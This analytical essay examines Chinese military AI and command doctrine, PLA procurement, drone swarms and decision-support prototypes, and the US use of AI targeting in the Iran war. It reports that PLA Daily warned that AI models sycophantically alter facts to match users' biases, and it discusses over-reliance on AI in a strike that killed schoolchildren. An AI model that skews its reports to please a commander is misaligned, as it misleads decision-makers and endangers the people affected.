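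The most interesting of these pieces appeared on 5 November in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's own newspaper. It argues that AI has improved sensing, calculation and accuracy and made the battlefield seem more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in every stage of intelligentized command and is now harder to see. Kania's case of machine-processed intelligence illustrates the same problem. A commander reading a report marked "unconfirmed" knows what to doubt, but may not when looking at a clean digital map. On 3 December *PLA Daily* returned to the more familiar position that human wisdom is irreplaceable in war, because people understand complex situations, make value judgments and bear ultimate responsibility.

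None of this is doctrine, which would consist of orders, regulations and official texts that tell units what to do. The theory articles in *PLA Daily* are contributions to a debate in which the writers contradict each other. China's 2019 defence white paper, which does state the government's position, said only that intelligentized war was coming into view. In 2020, Iida found no sign that the PLA was organising or equipping units for it. Even so, *PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so a message that it repeats for years deserves more weight than a single essay.

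### Lim's argument about Xi and his generals

For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the final decision or responsibility to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The usual reason given was that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim calls human control a promise that the PLA may no longer be able to keep.

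The PLA was running out of experienced commanders even as it insisted that they were irreplaceable. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, a discipline official who had never commanded troops in the field, was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022. The post of Joint Staff chief was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

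Lim sees the purges and the turn to AI as responses to the same problem of how Xi can control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. On this reading, Xi purges commanders because he distrusts them, and he hopes machines can make up for their shortcomings. He is also willing to tolerate the hollowing out of the commission.

The newspaper counts support the first step less strongly than they seem to. *PLA Daily* articles affirming the commander's authority became 3.4 times as common, but articles on AI also became 2.6 times as common, rising from 967 to 2,513. For every hundred articles on AI, the number affirming human authority rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1. Articles linking AI with command roughly tripled, so most of the increase probably came from writing more about the subject. Lim says the counts cannot show what officers privately believe, and he treats them as evidence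 of the institution's commitment. That is reasonable for a theme repeated so often, although the newspaper also printed Li Minghai's forecast of strategic decisions made without people.

The link between the purges and AI is harder to establish. Xi's dismissal of generals shows that he distrusted them, but not that software has taken over any of their work. The PLA was interested in AI for command long before these investigations. Lim's thesis is also weakened because Zhang and Liu worked at the strategic level, where Yuan Yi and his co-authors wanted AI only to assist. A leader so worried about control might also distrust a machine whose reasoning he cannot follow, as Kania's forecast allows.

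Part of Lim's argument holds whatever Xi's motives are. A human commander is a useful check on AI only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. An inexperienced commission that reads a machine's entire plan may catch few more errors than if it hadn't read the plan at all. The PLA could then keep its promise that a human will make every final decision and still lose much of the protection that human judgment was supposed to give. An exercise or regulation that gave software the missing officers' work would be better evidence for the rest of the argument.

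### What governments have promised

China's diplomats have been more definite about human control than its officers, though their wording is open to broad interpretation. In December 2016, China submitted a paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons, calling for fully autonomous weapons to be regulated under international law. Kania welcomed the paper but doubted that the PLA would feel bound, because it had tended to use international law against opponents, a practice it calls "legal warfare".

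In April 2018 China told a UN expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper that month described such a weapon as one that, among other things, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be switched off once started, and kills regardless of conditions and targets. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. The description would not cover a drone swarm that chose its own targets if its operators could recall it. Nor would it cover the machines in Chen's future war, which people would still supervise.

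US policy also leaves room for autonomous weapons. A 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Ashton Carter went further as defense secretary when he declared that the US military would "never" pursue "true autonomy", but a successor can drop a declaration more easily than a directive. The American rule is more useful than the Chinese definition because it applies to weapons that armies want. The PLA has no publicly known equivalent. Neither government's wording settles Kania's case, in which a person makes the decision but a machine has chosen what that person sees.

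The United States and China have found it easiest to agree on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This required little change from the PLA, whose own theorists already reserved control of weapons of mass destruction for humans. The statement covered only the decision itself, so a leader who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI warning system would not have violated it.

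Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks contained it. China said that AI should remain "always under human control" but did not include the specific commitment on military decisions, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even if both sides accept Bessent's version, they have yet to define "involved", so the word could cover a commander who signs a plan without reading it.

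## What China has built since 2017, and what recent wars show

By 2017 the PLA had a prototype of AI-assisted command. Liu Zhong's laboratory at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had worked since 2006 on automating command systems. Kania found reports that his team finished a new system by December 2015 and gave it to some units, at least for trials. Admirers called it an "external brain" (外脑) for commanders. She found no detailed description of what it did, so it could have been anything from a better digital map to software that drafted whole plans. She thought PLA researchers might also build their own version of Deep Green, a Pentagon project they had studied.

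Other early results were easier to observe. In September 2017 an AI called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in the finals of a national war-gaming contest. In June 2017 the state-owned defence company CETC flew a swarm of 119 small fixed-wing drones, up from 67 the previous November. The drones took off by catapult and flew in complex formations. Media reports also included a computer animation of a swarm hunting and dive-bombing a missile launcher.

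There is more evidence of China's military AI now than in 2017, but most of it is still indirect. Experts told Euronews reporter Desmarais (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite the country's public displays.

### What the PLA asked to buy

The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, had a model translate them, and read a large share themselves. They had no access to classified purchases, and they did not count requests by type because many covered several tasks.

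Their study focused on command, intelligence, targeting, communications and cyber operations. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for tools to find, identify and track targets, and a few were for tools to assess damage after a strike. Many were for detecting ships and submarines, since American submarines are among the PLA's main worries in a war over Taiwan. The PLA also wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect material in at least ten languages, and a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly its own personnel.

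The requests support Kania's expectation that the PLA would emphasize decision support. They are weaker evidence that this interest is unusual. Probasco and colleagues list comparable systems in the United States, Israel and Ukraine, but they think the PLA wants such software partly because it distrusts the judgment of its own officers, which may be an unusual motive.

Some requests were for software to analyze news, social media and business data and predict unrest and political tension abroad. Such software would be hard to test, as the Soviet VRYAN system was. Probasco and colleagues worry about its effect on deterrence. If the United States sends an aircraft carrier as a warning, it can guess how a Chinese general will interpret the move, but not how software will score it alongside thousands of news reports.

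A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted something and thought a company might supply it, but not that it arrived, worked or reached a combat unit. Probasco and colleagues say they could not measure adoption. Most of these projects had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system, so they look like experiments.

### Military-civil fusion and private suppliers

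Contracts are firmer evidence than requests because a supplier has agreed to deliver. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards from the same two years and identifies 1,560 winning organisations. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* adds that only 338 of them won more than once. If each award had a single winner, those 338, about a fifth of the suppliers, won about 1,635 of the contracts, or 57 percent.

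In 2017 Kania could point to only a few cases, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which had received a licence to supply the PLA in 2014. The later figures suggest real progress. They include universities and state-owned companies, though, so 1,560 is not a count of private firms. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out young start-ups. (The PLA evidently makes exceptions, since it sought models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023.)

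Kania expected the PLA to draw on commercial AI more easily than the Pentagon would. Chinese contract numbers cannot show whether it now does. The American targeting system used in the Iran war, discussed below, also came from a private company.

### Swarms, ships and simulators

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA prominently displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that these vehicles exist, but little about what they can do without an operator.

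A test in January 2026 is more informative. C4ISRNET's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes state television footage of one soldier supervising about 200 drones. Giving each drone ten seconds of attention would take the soldier more than half an hour, so the drones must have operated mostly on their own. It is unclear whether they could do so while an enemy jammed their communications. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told C4ISRNET that the PLA had taken the lead over the US military in swarms, and pointed to the drone carriers it already has in service. Swarms seem the most plausible area for a Chinese lead, although nobody has seen a Chinese swarm in combat.

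China is also bringing AI into its conventional forces. Its navy is adding an algorithm to the frigate *Qinzhou* to cover blind spots in the ship's air defences. In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system", which helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources in mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026).

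Training has moved in the direction Kania described. She reported in 2017 that Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University wanted an artificially intelligent "Blue Force", the PLA's name for the mock enemy in an exercise. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, October 2026), a *PLA Daily* report, describes a Rocket Force brigade that trains against one. Soldiers had felt that the brigade's earlier simulator was like a video game. The new one copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a digital battlefield and records which team reacts slowly. Instructors used to judge this partly on impressions.

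The reporters watched a crew try and fail to jam an incoming drone, then aim a weapon at it as it closed from five kilometres to one. But the exercise directors told the crew that the jamming had failed, so the simulated enemy may be less independent than the article suggests. The article is still good evidence that at least one combat brigade uses AI in its training.

### The NUDT command aid

In the spring of 2026 several outlets reported that a Chinese AI had outperformed human commanders. The reports described a paper that Bo Huang and other NUDT researchers published on 12 March in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The fullest account is CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The system combines language models with live battlefield data for a battalion headquarters. It picks out the important reports and shows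 the commander what information is still missing, as a good staff officer would.

The researchers tested it in a simulated beach landing, with troops and armour pushing inland while electronic jamming disrupted communications. They compared it with five military experts who averaged 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare.

The reports differ on the main result. According to CW Pakistan's headline, the AI decided 43 percent faster than human commanders, and The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* also compares it with experienced commanders. But the body of CW Pakistan's article says the command team acted 43 percent faster "than before", which would compare people using the AI with people working without it. That is a smaller claim, and it fits a tool designed to advise. The percentage is also ambiguous. A decision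 that used to take 100 seconds might now take 57 seconds if the time fell by 43 percent, or 70 seconds if the speed rose by 43 percent.

None of these figures measures whether the decisions were good. The other headline figure, accuracy above 90 percent, measures how well the system recalls or identifies important information. If 200 important reports reached the headquarters, the system could miss nearly 20, and missing one about a minefield might matter more than the time saved.

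It is also unclear whether any battalion uses the system. The South China Morning Post's *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent* calls it "reportedly deployed", while The Defense Post describes a test. CW Pakistan reports that the researchers have built it into a command platform that can support battalion operations. Together, the accounts are evidence of a working prototype that has done well in one simulation. The PLA has no recent landing of its own to check that simulation against.

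Nouwens is much more cautious in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research. PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development, but she places it on a "distant" horizon. The two assessments conflict less than they appear to, because sorting reports for a battalion of several hundred soldiers is a far smaller job than running the "command brain" that PLA writers imagine for a whole campaign. Nouwens expects the PLA to use simulations to train its inexperienced forces and to produce data for that future system.

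The PLA has tried giving AI a larger role, under strict limits. In 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* described an experiment in which a team led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing confined an AI commander to a laboratory and left real command authority with people. Systems closer to the troops have been given more limited tasks. One is "Aiwu LLM+", from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Defense One (2025) describes it as a combination of language models and virtual assistants that helps with planning tasks.

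### Data, chips and trust

The data shortage Kania noted in 2017 has persisted. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told C4ISRNET that the PLA lacks the operational data the US military has gathered over decades of fighting abroad. She also saw an unresolved conflict between China's centralised command and the delegated decisions that AI needs to be useful.

Language models make the scarcity of military data less of a problem for some tasks. Li, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, worked on software that finds names, places and organisations in text. Li and Liu work for a body under the Central Military Commission. They described the scarcity of labelled military data as a persistent limitation, but found that they could adapt a small general-purpose model with modest resources. This works because such a model has already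 been trained on ordinary text, but there is no comparable body of text on how an American fleet would respond to a Chinese attack.

An earlier model, ChatBIT, shows how hard it is to tell whether such adaptation has succeeded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wanted to stop language models from inventing facts about military affairs. In *大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知*, they describe how they built ChatBIT by training LLaMA-13B, an open model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 military dialogues. It beat a similar model on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. But an answer that gets only the number of missiles wrong can still score well on both.

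Access to chips also limits the PLA. The United States restricts sales of advanced Nvidia and AMD processors to China, but Probasco and colleagues found requests for them. In March 2026 Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted chips, and in August Bloomberg reported that at least seven university laboratories supporting the PLA had sought Nvidia chips. The Modern War Institute at West Point, cited by C4ISRNET, judged the US military's lead in AI "commanding" and counted more than 4,000 American data centres against some 400 in China, though this count does not reflect their size. A chip shortage is most limiting when training the largest models, but a headquarters could run a small model like ChatBIT on modest equipment.

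By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. In the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors. For the PLA, a delay of months in civilian models probably matters less than the years an army can take to test software, connect it to its radars and teach people to use it.

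The last obstacle is that officers may have reason not to believe the software. According to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), *PLA Daily* warned in June 2026 that AI models alter facts to suit their users' biases, and called this a "severe threat". The PLA wants AI because it doubts its officers, but a general who turns to software because his staff will not contradict him gains nothing if the software's output is skewed toward his views too. Sam Bresnick, one of the procurement researchers, told C4ISRNET that Chinese officials fear AI could produce information that goes against Xi's and the Party's ideals. A model trained to avoid such information might also omit bad news that a commander needs.

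### The Iran war and the school in Minab

All this Chinese evidence comes from peacetime. The United States has used AI on a large scale in combat, in the war it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That war is a useful test of Chen Hanghui's argument about speed, but it is evidence about the US military, not the PLA.

Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, but people may still have kept up, because the time available for each target depends on how many teams shared the work. Fifty teams working around the clock would have had about 72 minutes for each target, and ten teams about 14. Planners can also prepare targets before a war starts. The total shows that a headquarters with AI can produce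 strikes very quickly, but not how carefully anyone examined them or whether so many strikes brought the war's aims closer.

One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

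The reported causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer could have checked the plan against the database, found that they agreed, and approved the strike. Only a recent photograph or some other independent source would have exposed the error. If people ignored warnings, the headquarters had the right information and mishandled it. If officers relied too much on AI, they treated its recommendation as if someone had already verified it. Amodei's statement that a human decides could be true in all of these cases, so it is weak evidence of how much control people had.

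Minab also differed from missile defence, where Chen's argument is strongest, because a building does not move and an attacker can usually spend another hour checking it without losing much. Attackers do have reasons to hurry at the start of a war, above all to hit mobile launchers before they scatter, but those reasons do not apply to every target. If haste contributed to the deaths, much of it came from the American choice to strike so many targets at once, not from an enemy who was deciding faster.

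Chinese officers followed the war closely. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted more PLA commentary on the American use of AI. In April the PLA's newspaper called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and its adoption "inevitable", according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. China had also warned the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" on the battlefield. In August, according to Bloomberg, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote in *China Military Science* that the PLA should use algorithms to devise the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

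Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told C4ISRNET that he saw no reason the PLA would not learn from the American example and use a similar capability. The PLA could probably copy the software more easily than the experience behind it. Chinese officers approving the targets it suggests would have less practice than the Americans at recognising bad ones.
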